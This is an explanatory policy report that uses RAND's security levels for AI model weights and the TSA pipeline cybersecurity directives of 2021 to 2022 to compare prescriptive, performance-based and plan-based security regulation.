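# Prescriptive and Performance-Based Cybersecurity Rules, and Which Suits the Security of AI Model Weights

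## Model weights, security levels and three kinds of rule

Governments can use different kinds of rule to make companies protect their computer systems. A prescriptive rule names the control to install, and often how and by when. It might require a certain kind of login, or a software update within a set number of days. A performance-based rule, which some writers call outcome-based, names the result to achieve and lets the company choose the means. Regulators of pipelines, chemical plants, nuclear plants and the electric grid have all had to choose between these styles or mix them. The US Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, issued a prescriptive order in 2021 and replaced it with a performance-based one in 2022.

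Anyone who wants to write security rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now faces the same choice. The main thing to protect is a very large file of numbers.

### What a thief gets from the weights

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot produces its answers through a long calculation. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that are set during training, when a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers to improve its answers. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

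*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit US research organisation RAND, explains why it focuses on the weights. Producing them takes computing power, data and years of research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of this and needs only two other things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, while a stolen weight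 file works at once.

The theft is also permanent. A company can change a leaked password, but the weights are themselves the valuable thing, and the owner cannot disable a stolen copy. The owner may not even notice the theft, because the original is still in place. The owner also loses control over how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do this when the model runs on a thief's machine.

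Experience with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, shows that anyone can do little to control a model once its weights are out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, notes that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) or jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model ignores its restrictions). Both problems also apply to stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

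A fine after a theft therefore does not undo the harm, so a rule on weights has to prevent the theft. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the files. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, so a company can spot or block a copy on its way out more easily than it could a stolen document. However, customers expect to use the models online at any hour, so the company cannot simply lock the weights away.

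### Five grades of attacker, five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. With the help of about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND drew up two matching scales. The first grades attacks by the resources behind them, from operational capacity 1 (OC1) to OC5. The second grades defences, from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and each level is meant to stop attacks with the same number.

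| Attack grade | Roughly what the attackers have | Who this includes | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers who attack at random | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, some tools already in place | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 likely stops most of them |
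| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | A hundred people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state help such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most of them |
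| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that those states rank highest | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

The grades describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it spreads its attacks widely and as OC3 when it spends months on a single company. The budget ceiling rises unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND presents the grades as thresholds along a continuum, each including all the capacities below it, and describes the figures as rough. OC3 is the most mixed grade because it includes both criminal gangs and unhappy employees. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either takes about the same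 investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

RAND words its definitions more cautiously towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations listed for that level. A legislator who copied these words into a statute would have to decide how many failed attacks make "most" and what evidence makes a claim plausible. Defining a level also doesn't guarantee that anyone can meet it, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

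RAND defines each security level by a result: an attacker of a stated strength fails. This is what matters most for the choice of rule. The definitions do not mention controls such as encryption, guards and login methods. RAND lists these separately as benchmarks, which it offers as guidance and not as a compliance standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same five attack grades to algorithmic insights, the research techniques behind the models. The grades carried over unchanged, but the controls did not, because people can pass on an idea in conversation but not a file of several terabytes. The paper labels the levels WSL1 to WSL5 for weights (the same as SL1 to SL5) and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. In its example, a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

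The result here is the ability to resist attacks, not a clean record. A company with SL1 defences is still at SL1 even if no serious attacker has tried to steal its model weights. A clean record would also be weak evidence of that ability, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Three kinds of rule

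There is a third type of rule besides prescriptive and performance-based ones. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in: planning, acting, or outputs, which include side effects on the public such as pollution or accidents. A technology-based rule, which is another name for a prescriptive rule, applies to the acting stage and specifies equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to outputs and specifies results the company must achieve or avoid. A management-based rule, or more plainly a plan-based rule, applies to the planning stage and requires the company to study its own hazards and write its own internal rules for dealing with them.

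Their main example is the regulation of meat plants. US law required government inspectors to check carcasses by sight and smell, which catches rot but tends to miss bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a plan-based rule. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. The department's inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples, and find a plant in violation if its plan is inadequate, but the department does not have to approve the plan in advance.

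Other plan-based rules differ on these points. The 1992 US rule on dangerous chemicals, which followed the 1984 Bhopal disaster, requires a hazard analysis, written operating procedures and a compliance audit every three years. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to write a plan for using less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify it, but not to carry it out. A full plan-based rule requires a company to analyse its risks, write a plan, submit it for review and follow it. A rule that doesn't require the company to follow its plan relies on managers choosing to act on the savings or dangers they find.

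Coglianese and Lazer also say the choice of rule should depend on whether the government can measure the output at reasonable cost, and on whether the companies are alike and their technology stable. If the companies are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can work out one good method and require it. If the output is measurable, a performance-based rule will usually cost less for the same benefit, since each company can find its own cheapest way to comply. Requiring plans is most useful when neither condition holds. The companies then know far more than the government about their own risks, and the requirement is meant to make use of that knowledge. The danger is that a company will use its freedom to write a plan that suits itself.

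By this test, rules that require plans seem to suit weight security, because the technology changes quickly and a regulator cannot count thefts that nobody has detected. But the argument is suggestive at best. Coglianese and Lazer drew it from food poisoning, chemical accidents and pollution, none of which involves an opponent who studies the defences and looks for gaps.

Real regimes seldom use only one type of rule. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven US compliance regimes and sketches several possible ones for AI developers. The strictest of these combines prescriptive, outcome-based and "risk-informed" requirements, sorts models into tiers by risk, and requires developers to submit security plans for approval. The three types are therefore best treated as ways to write an individual requirement, and one statute may contain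 all three.

### The same duty, written three ways

Take an ordinary problem: keeping outsiders out of employees' email. A regulator could write the duty like this.

- Prescriptive: "Every employee shall log in to company email with a password of at least twelve characters and a six-digit code sent by text message."
- Performance-based: "An outsider who has learned an employee's password shall not be able to read that employee's email."
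- Plan-based: "The company shall determine how outsiders could get into employees' email, write a plan to prevent it, submit the plan to the regulator for review, and follow the plan once the regulator has accepted it."

The prescriptive text is the easiest to obey and to check. A small company knows what to buy, and an inspector can confirm compliance by watching someone log in. But a company that obeys the rule can still have its email broken into if a criminal persuades the phone company to move an employee's number to another phone, where the login code then arrives. A competitor that gave its staff physical security keys, which this attack does not defeat, would be in breach unless the rule allowed substitutes.

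Under the performance-based rule, the competitor complies and the company that relied on text messages has to find something better, without any change to the rule's wording. But the inspector now has to test the system, for instance by trying to get in with a real password. The small company has to work out for itself what is good enough, and may guess wrong.

The plan-based text makes security depend more on the official's review. An official with time and expertise may send back a plan that relies on text messages, but one without them may accept it, and the company will then be fully compliant but no safer than under the prescriptive text.

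### Grades of protection, and rules that go out of date

The email example has a single level of protection. Weights need several, because the harm a thief could do depends on the model, and the measures that would stop a spy agency are far too expensive to require for every model. A performance-based rule can set the level through its description of the attacker. Replacing "an outsider who has learned an employee's password" with "ten professionals with several months and $1 million" makes the duty much heavier without changing the rest of the sentence. A prescriptive rule needs a separate list of controls for each level, and somebody has to judge whether each list would stop the attacker it is meant for. Under a plan-based rule, the company must know which attacker to plan for, or it will choose one itself.

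General security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND found that organisations can then reach wildly different ideas of what robust security requires. It considered this tolerable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when the public bears the loss. RAND also saw a risk that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs and towards a ready-made list.

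Prescriptive rules also become outdated. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a required technology may look effective when the rule is adopted and later prove a poor choice, and that the requirement itself removes a company's reason to look for anything better. In practice, rules lag behind technology because the research, drafting and enforcement needed to amend them cost money. Keeping up is especially hard in AI security, where RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defences to change rapidly within a few years. It described confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, as a strategic next step that was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. A law written then could have left the technique out or required it too early.

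Performance-based wording also ages, though more slowly than prescriptive wording. RAND expects new tools to make existing attacks easier to carry out, so the $1,000 budget that marks an amateur attacker (OC1) will buy a stronger attack in later years than it did in 2024. A company required to stop OC1 attacks must therefore do more each year under the same wording. The rule stays current without an amendment, but a company that complies today can fall out of compliance without changing anything.

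## The 2021 pipeline directive: fixed controls and why operators objected

On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted its pipeline because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Colonial provides nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel, around 100 million gallons a day, according to the trade site Security Intelligence. The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, do not seem to have touched the pumps. *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, repeats reports that Colonial itself switched off the systems that run the pipeline to keep the infection from reaching them from its office computers. Parts of the region ran short of gasoline.

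Two kinds of computer were therefore involved. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and files, while operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Much of the later dispute was about rules that suit IT but fit OT badly.

Before the attack, the federal government did not regulate the cybersecurity of oil and gas pipelines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) notes. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published guidelines and relied on companies to follow them. It also visited companies that consented and took them through a 210-question form.

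### The emergency power

A US agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect. But under 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2)(A), if the head of TSA determines that a regulation or security directive must be issued immediately to protect transportation security, the agency issues it without notice, public comment or prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. This power applies despite any other law or executive order, including an order that requires a cost-benefit analysis.

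The Transportation Security Oversight Board reviews a directive after it is issued, and the directive lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it. The board consists of five cabinet members, the Director of National Intelligence and a representative of the National Security Council, or their delegates. All are in the executive branch, so the companies get no hearing there.

TSA used the power twice in two months. Its first directive took effect on 28 May 2021 and required fairly little. Operators had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom the government could reach at any time, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines within 30 days. The directive left each company to plan how to close the gaps it found.

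The second directive, Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02, specified the controls. TSA issued it on 19 July 2021, it took effect a week later, and it was due to expire after a year. It applied only to the operators of roughly 100 pipelines and gas facilities that TSA considered most critical.

### What the directive required

According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), operators had to carry out specified measures against cyberattack, write a contingency and response plan, and have an outside party review the design of their systems every year. DHS took the measures from NIST guidelines and recent alerts by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian cybersecurity body.

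TSA sent the text of the measures directly to the companies instead of publishing it, and treated it as Sensitive Security Information, a legal category that limits who may see transport security material. The restriction also covered the records that companies produced to show compliance. So the public knew the three headings but not the specific controls, their technical settings or their deadlines. By January 2025, however, DHS described every directive in the series as available on TSA's website.

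CSO's *TSA issues second cybersecurity directive for pipeline companies* (2021) has the fullest list of the directive's controls from the time, based on people close to the pipeline owners who had seen the document. SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility* and SC Media's *Revisions to TSA pipeline cyber rules highlight delicate balance* give details on passwords and updates. TSA's chief information officer described the paperwork in a memo to the White House budget office days before the directive came out (Roberts, *Emergency Information Collection Request (ICR)*).

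| Subject | What operators reportedly had to do | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Change all of them, including those on industrial systems | CSO, SecurityWeek |
| Login | Add multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), on devices as well as office accounts | CSO, SC Media |
| Software updates | Install security patches on shorter timelines | SC Media |
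| Segmentation | Divide networks, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another | CSO |
| Malicious software | Run antivirus and detection tools; disable Microsoft macros (small programs inside office documents) | CSO |
| Industrial controllers | Take measures, not described in public, on the small computers that operate pumps and valves | CSO |
| Network traffic and access | Control what enters and leaves the network; apply "zero trust", which means checking every request even from inside | CSO |
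| Response plan | Adopt a plan for keeping operations going during an attack; show TSA evidence on request | Roberts |
| Outside review | Obtain a written report each year, record which recommendations the company accepts or rejects, and keep the report for two years | Roberts |

CSO's sources said the deadlines ranged from 60 to 365 days but did not say which deadline applied to which control. Some tasks recurred, and a later TSA fact sheet mentions a seven-day cycle for certain actions. Within seven days of each deadline, a responsible executive had to certify to TSA by email that the company had met it. Security Intelligence reports a maximum fine of $11,904 a day.

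By the definitions used earlier, the directive was a mixed rule. The upper part of the table is prescriptive. The response plan and the outside review are closer to a plan-based rule, since a company could reject the reviewer's advice if it documented the decision. The directive also had an equivalence clause, which lets a company replace a named control with another that does the same job. Operators could propose these "alternative measures" to TSA, company by company and segment by segment. They could also opt out of a measure they believed would create a safety problem or disrupt the pipeline.

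### Why a password reset is harder on a pipeline

A company can change every office password in a day or two. An administrator marks all the passwords in one central directory as expired, and each employee picks a new one at the next login. Someone who gets it wrong calls the help desk and loses half an hour.

On operational technology the same order runs into trouble at almost every step.

1. The company has to find the passwords. Pump stations and valve sites often contain controllers that each store their own, and nobody can expire them all from one screen.
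2. Someone has to reach the devices. Security Intelligence describes companies sending technicians to each far-flung control box. One of the largest North American operators has more than 750 sites and 5,000 operational devices, according to a supplier quoted by SecurityWeek. If a crew could finish one site per working day, a single crew would need about three years, and twelve crews about three months.
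3. The technicians have to change both ends of a connection. Control-room software may log in to a remote controller with a stored password in order to read the pressure there. If a technician changes the password on the controller only, the control room loses sight of that station until somebody corrects the other end.
4. Some equipment has to stop or restart to accept a change. An office can restart a server at night. SC Media reports that many pipeline companies lack the spare equipment that would let them switch off a critical system at will, so they have to wait for a planned shutdown or interrupt the flow.
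5. The new password has to work in an emergency. An operator who faces a sudden rise in pressure and cannot log in may close a valve too late.

A ten-year-old password on a pipeline company's controllers is still a real weakness, because a thief who has it can use it. But a reset may not be the best remedy. The same supplier, Duncan Greatwood of the security company Xage, described how the large operator put an access-control layer in front of its old devices, so that anyone trying to reach them had to pass the new check first. The devices stayed as they were, and TSA approved the arrangement as a substitute. Greatwood had a product to sell, but his example shows how a company could achieve the rule's purpose without following its instruction.

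Updates and multi-factor login raise similar problems. A controller in a roadside cabinet may not support a second proof of identity, and often no person logs in to it. The industrial security company Dragos lists multi-factor login among the requirements that much embedded equipment could not easily meet.

Model weights sit mostly on modern servers in data centres, which are more like a pipeline operator's office systems than its valve sites, and a failed login there does not cause a physical accident such as a burst pipe. An AI developer therefore could not use the pipeline operators' safety argument in full. The third step probably does apply, since the automated systems that train and serve models also log in to one another with stored credentials.

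### The objections

Operators complained almost immediately. At a Senate hearing on 27 July 2021, TSA Administrator David Pekoske acknowledged their concerns that the timelines were aggressive and that changing major equipment could be unsafe, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He said operators could propose alternatives, which TSA reviewed "relatively quickly".

On 24 August GPA Midstream (2021) and six other trade associations, which between them represented almost every part of the US pipeline business, sent Pekoske a joint letter. It makes several separate complaints:

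- TSA had imposed prescriptive requirements without knowing what protections each company already had, and these might conflict with TSA's own guidelines and with other federal safety rules.
- The schedule could force operators to choose between complying and running safely.
- TSA had answered administrative questions about the directive but left technical ones open while the deadlines approached.
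- Nobody knew by what criteria TSA would judge a proposed alternative, how long it would take, or what a company could do if TSA refused.
- The scope was vague. Some companies were guessing whether their finance and personnel networks counted, and might spend money there that did nothing for the pipeline.
- TSA had skipped public notice and comment, and it had not shared the threat intelligence that supposedly justified the rush.

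The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism* cites ruder criticism from Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, who told Politico in March 2022 that TSA "has screwed this up". Ron Fabela of SynSaber, another industrial security company, told The Record that the directive was full of buzzwords and requirements that did not apply to pipelines. Both companies sell security to industrial operators and stood to gain from rules that favour specialist products for operational technology over general office controls. That is a reason to discount the tone, but not the specific point about controllers, which people with different interests also made.

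Secrecy also did practical harm. Dragos notes that operators could obtain the directive but faced restrictions on sharing it with contractors and vendors. These are often the people who install and maintain the equipment, so a company would have had to ask them for work without showing them the rule that required it. Outside experts could not examine the controls either. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it wrote a confidential list of controls for model weights, because cloud providers and chip suppliers would have to help carry it out.

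### Prescription or haste?

The associations' letter mixes complaints about the kind of rule with complaints about how TSA made it. If TSA had published the same list of controls as a draft, taken comments for a year and then set generous deadlines, only the complaints about the kind of rule would have remained.

| Objection | Would an open process and longer deadlines have met it? | Main cause |
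|---|---|---|
| Some named controls do not suit controllers and other old equipment | Only in part: comments might have removed the worst items, but one list would still cover very different systems | Prescription |
| Deadlines too short, some of them falling in winter | Yes | Haste |
| Unclear which networks the rule covers | Mostly | Haste |
| Technical questions unanswered | Mostly | Haste |
| No criteria or timetable for judging alternatives | Partly: TSA could have published criteria, but would still have had to judge each case | Both |
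| No formal notice and comment | Yes | Lack of consultation |
| Threat intelligence not shared | No, and the same complaint could arise under any kind of rule | Secrecy |

By this count, most of the listed objections concern haste, consultation and secrecy. *Emergency Cybersecurity Regulations in the Pipeline Industry* (December 2021), a review by the law firm Morgan Lewis, groups the difficulties in much the same way, under the missing comment period, the deadlines, the scope and the purchase of equipment. The difficulty with equipment was partly bad luck, because supply chains were strained in 2021 and gas utilities had to buy and install it during the cold months, when an interruption is most harmful.

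The complaint about consultation is also somewhat overstated. The associations wrote in their letter that they had raised concerns while TSA was drafting the directive and that TSA had adopted some of their recommendations. But TSA did not use the formal procedure, which requires an agency to publish its proposed text and respond publicly to comments. In October 2021 a group of senators asked the DHS inspector general to examine how TSA had consulted the industry and why it had withheld drafts from Congress.

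However, the number of complaints about a problem is a poor guide to how serious it is. A late answer to a technical question causes harm once, while a control that doesn't suit a piece of equipment remains a problem for as long as the rule is in force. The password reset involved both causes. With three years to do it, a company could have reset passwords during planned shutdowns, but it would still have had to reset them on devices that a better barrier already protected, or ask TSA for permission not to.

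### The case for the list

DHS said it had carefully evaluated each measure and judged it critical given the current threat, and the oversight board unanimously agreed in August 2021 that TSA's directive should be in place. Because the threat information was secret, outsiders could not check how urgent the matter was.

Roberts's memo makes the more ordinary argument that many of the measures already existed in guidance and standards, that many operators had probably adopted them to some degree, and that the government wanted to make them compulsory quickly for every critical operator. This is a fair defence against the charge that TSA invented impractical demands. It also helps to explain why operators objected, because a company can skip the items in a guideline that do not fit its equipment, but not once the guideline becomes an order.

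Morgan Lewis adds that security competes with other spending inside companies, and managers may put it off for years. A mandatory minimum removes that choice and can release money for work the security staff already wanted to do. A pipeline company that is also a regulated utility may recover the cost from customers more easily when a federal rule requires the spending. A fixed list of controls probably compels spending better than a broad outcome does, because a manager can more easily dispute whether the company already meets an outcome than whether someone has changed the passwords.

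By mid-2022, TSA had received no notice that the directive had disrupted a pipeline. Fewer than ten notices had warned of possible future disruption, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which regulates pipeline safety, found no such risk in any of them. These figures are evidence against the more alarming predictions in the associations' letter. They are weaker evidence that the controls were safe for every pipeline, because operators who expected trouble could opt out or apply for an alternative, and hundreds of those applications were still open.

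### Directive 02B and the queue of requests

TSA amended the directive on 17 December 2021. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022), TSA made the changes after industry feedback and consultation with CISA, and the new version, Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02B, gave operators more flexibility in meeting the same requirements. The text was again confidential, so DHS's description gives few details.

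A TSA fact sheet that SC Media obtained in 2022 describes one change to the directive. TSA lengthened the cycle for certain actions from 7 days to 15, which settled 41 requests for alternatives at once because the problem in those requests was speed. The fact sheet does not name the revision, but it is very probably 02B, the only amendment that DHS lists between the original directive and the July 2022 rewrite.

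The rest were harder. Operators had sent in more than 380 requests, nearly four for each covered operator. Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022) reported that TSA had processed 41 of them. That count may understate the work done, because the substitute that TSA approved for Greatwood's customer was a separate decision about method, unrelated to a longer cycle. Even so, most of the requests were evidently still waiting a year after Pekoske had promised quick reviews. SecurityWeek, citing a May 2022 Politico report, says the requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team.

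The fact sheet did not describe the remaining requests, so the published figures don't show how many came from ill-fitting controls and how many from short deadlines. The 02B amendment provides a rough test because it relaxed the timing, which should have reduced the complaints if short deadlines were the only problem. But Lee's attack in the press came three months later, and the queue was still there in the summer. This suggests that much of the trouble came from the required controls themselves, though some operators may simply have wanted as little regulation as possible.

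TSA was also short of staff. It had six people working on pipeline cybersecurity in 2018 and 39 in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Mr. David P. Pekoske* (2022). SC Media gives a lower figure for 2022, just over 20, perhaps because it counts only cyber specialists. TSA responded to the backlog with a "surge team" of cyber experts, policy writers and lawyers. Padraic O'Reilly of the security company CyberSaint told SC Media that TSA "was not necessarily equipped for this", and some senators wanted to move the job to the Department of Energy.

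An equivalence clause can keep a fixed list of controls flexible, but it gives the regulator many requests to review. For each one, an official must decide whether an unfamiliar arrangement on one particular system is as good as the control in the text. That takes the same expertise as reviewing a company's security plan, but the official has to work through hundreds of separate requests without a view of the whole system. A weight-security regulator would oversee far fewer companies than TSA's hundred or so. Its controls would become outdated faster, though, so each company might file more requests, and a slow answer could leave a developer using a weaker control than the one it wanted.

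In July 2022, TSA replaced the fixed list with a set of required outcomes. In a joint industry letter on the draft that June, GPA Midstream (2022) described TSA's difficulty in reviewing and approving alternatives as a driving reason for the change.

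## The 2022 rewrite: required outcomes, approved plans and yearly tests

TSA announced the new version, Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C, on 21 July 2022, and it took effect six days later. It covered the same roughly one hundred operators. TSA (2022) described the measures as performance-based "rather than prescriptive", and Administrator Pekoske said the agency recognised that every company is different. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) attributes the change to operators finding many of the 2021 requirements unworkable on their own systems.

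TSA has renewed the directive several times since then, with fairly small changes. The 2024 version, 02E, keeps the 2022 structure, and TSA's *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024) contains the text. TSA no longer treats the directive as confidential, so an operator can show it to the contractors who have to carry it out, but the plans and test results that companies submit are still confidential.

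### Which systems count

An operator starts by identifying its "Critical Cyber Systems", which are any IT or operational technology systems, or data, whose compromise could result in operational disruption. This can include business services. A billing system would count, for example, if the company would stop pumping without it.

This partly answers the 2021 complaint that nobody knew whether the rule covered finance and personnel networks. The company now decides first which of its systems are critical. TSA can ask how it reached its conclusion and, after consulting the company, add systems to the list. A company that finds it has no critical systems has 60 days to tell TSA.

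The company also has some influence over the test. Operational disruption means an interruption of "business critical functions", and the 2024 wording lets the company decide what those are. TSA said the new term was not intended to change which systems companies must identify as critical. But a company that defined its functions narrowly would still have a shorter list of critical systems, at least until TSA objected.

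### Four outcomes

For its critical systems, each operator must reach four outcomes:

- Segmentation: a break-in on the office side should not disrupt the pipeline's controls, or the reverse. The company lists the connections between the two sides and every outside connection to the controls, divides its systems into zones, and explains how it will stop unauthorised traffic between them.
- Access control: unauthorised people should not be able to get into critical systems, on site or remotely. Each account should be able to do only what its user's job requires, and staff may share accounts only where operations depend on it.
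- Monitoring: the company should be able to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. It has to keep and analyse logs, and be able to cut the industrial controls off from an infected office network.
- Patching: the company should reduce the risk from software that lacks security updates, using its own method for ranking urgency.

The segmentation outcome bears most directly on the Colonial shutdown. With good segmentation, a company in that position might be able to keep pumping.

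None of the four outcomes describes an attacker. "Prevent unauthorized access" sounds absolute, but no company can keep out every intruder, so somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. In RAND's scale, that amount is set by the description of the attacker, while under the directive TSA's reviewers decide it for each company. The directive has only one level, so the same wording applies to a company that moves ten times as much fuel as another.

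### Three duties before and after

The difference from 2021 is easiest to see in the individual duties.

| Subject | 2021 directive, as reported | Rewritten directive, in its 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Change all of them, including those on industrial systems | Write a schedule for resets; for any component left off the schedule, document another safeguard and a timeframe for completing it |
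| Login | Add multi-factor authentication, on devices as well as office accounts | Use multi-factor authentication, or other controls that reduce the risk by a comparable amount; name the substitute for any control-room workstation that goes without |
| Software updates | Install security patches on shorter timelines | Keep critical patches current, on a timeline based on the company's own ranking of risk; where a patch would severely degrade operations, describe the substitute and its timeline |

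Each new requirement includes an alternative for operators that cannot meet it. In 2021 an operator that could not reset the passwords on its valve controllers had to apply to TSA for an alternative measure and wait for a decision. Now it can state in its plan that those controllers sit behind a separate access check, the arrangement Greatwood's customer needed special permission for. The rule limiting what each account can do has a similar alternative for equipment that cannot support such limits.

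TSA had in effect moved the equivalence clause from a separate procedure into the duties. An official reviewing a plan sees all of a company's substitutes together, next to the systems they protect. That seems a better use of scarce expertise than reviewing more than 380 separate requests, although a plan is much longer than a request.

### How a plan becomes binding

Operators set all this out in a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan. The plan must describe in detail the physical and digital controls the company will use to meet each requirement, and give a schedule for putting them in place. Operators had until 25 October 2022, 90 days after the directive took effect, to submit one.

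The industry had objected to both the deadline and the need for TSA's approval. TSA's draft gave operators 60 days. In June 2022, GPA Midstream and other industry groups wrote that there was "universal consensus" that this was too short, and asked for 120 to 180. They also had "grave concerns" about whether TSA could review nearly a hundred plans in reasonable time, given its trouble with the alternative measures. They proposed that each company instead certify its own plan and start following it, with TSA inspecting afterwards. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration already regulated pipeline safety this way. It had given operators a year to write a programme for managing the condition of their pipes, required them to follow it, and inspected them.

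TSA relaxed the deadline but kept the requirement for prior approval. It also set itself no deadline for reviewing the plans, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out at the time.

TSA attached the old directive, 02B, to the new one to avoid a gap. Until TSA approved its plan, an operator had to keep following 02B, along with any alternative measures TSA had already accepted, according to Bracewell's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Directive for Critical Pipeline and LNG Facilities*. The industry letter supported this. The arrangement was sensible because it kept every operator under binding rules throughout, but it put the burden of delay on the operators. A company waiting for approval still had to follow the list it had spent a year objecting to, so it had a reason to submit a good plan quickly, while TSA had no particular reason to hurry its review.

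Once TSA approves a plan, the operator must carry out every measure in it on schedule. TSA inspectors then check the operator against its own plan. In a statement supporting its request to keep collecting these documents, the agency describes the plan as a standard agreed with the operator, which it says removes "subjectivity from the process" (TSA, 2026).

A plan also has to change as equipment and threats do. The industry letter warned that TSA would have to approve changes even to policies and procedures, and that this would slow down improvements. The 2024 wording partly meets this concern:

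1. A change counts as permanent, and needs an amendment to the plan, only if the company means it to last 45 days or more.
2. The company has until 50 days after the change takes effect to file its request.
3. TSA may approve the amendment if it gives the level of security that the directive requires.
4. If TSA refuses, the company has 30 days to ask it to reconsider.

So a company can apparently install a better control first and ask permission afterwards, at the risk of having to undo the work. This small provision would matter a good deal in a rule on model weights, because a developer that had to wait for permission might run a weaker control for months after a stronger one became available. But a company could also run a worse control for several weeks before anyone at the regulator heard of it.

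### Drills and yearly assessments

The directive requires two more documents. One is a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which has four main objectives: contain infected machines quickly, separate the infected part of the network, keep clean backups, and be able to isolate the office and pipeline systems from each other. TSA does not approve this plan but can ask to see it. Most operators already had one, so this requirement caused little trouble.

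Every year the company must hold exercises that test at least two of the four objectives, and the staff responsible under the plan must take part. A company could cover all four in two years, but the wording doesn't require it to rotate them, so it could also test the same two every year.

The other document is the Cybersecurity Assessment Plan, in which the operator explains how it will check that its measures work. Under the 2022 version, an operator had to submit it within 60 days of the approval of its main plan. The assessments include a review of the network's design at least once every two years, with an analysis of real traffic and logs. They also include adversarial testing, in which a team plays the attacker. Penetration testing, a form of authorised break-in, appears in the text only for IT systems, probably because a simulated attack on live pump controls could cause an accident.

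Each year the company must assess at least a third of the measures in its approved plan, and all of them over any three-year period. It then sends TSA a report listing the methods it used and the results.

This improves on a rule that only requires a control to be present, because the company has to find out whether the control works. But a control that fails the week after its assessment may go unnoticed for almost three years, unless monitoring or a TSA inspection catches it first. That is a long time when attackers are looking for such failures. The company also does its own checking. In 2021 operators had to bring in an outside party every year to review the design of their systems, while the 2024 text requires a review every two years, which need not be done by an outsider.

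### Performance-based in name, plan-based in practice

The directive is mostly a plan-based rule by the definitions given earlier, although TSA calls it performance-based and its four headings read like results. The company studies its own systems, writes a plan, submits it for review and follows it.

Under the directive, an inspector checks whether the company has done what it committed to in its plan, whereas under a strictly performance-based rule, the inspector would test whether the pipeline keeps running when the office network goes down. A company that follows its approved plan is therefore probably in compliance even if it suffers a break-in, but it violates the directive if it permanently drops a useless measure without filing an amendment.

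Once TSA approves a company's plan, the plan works much like a prescriptive rule written for that company alone. TSA replaced one confidential list of measures for the whole industry with about a hundred confidential ones, which the companies drafted and TSA accepted.

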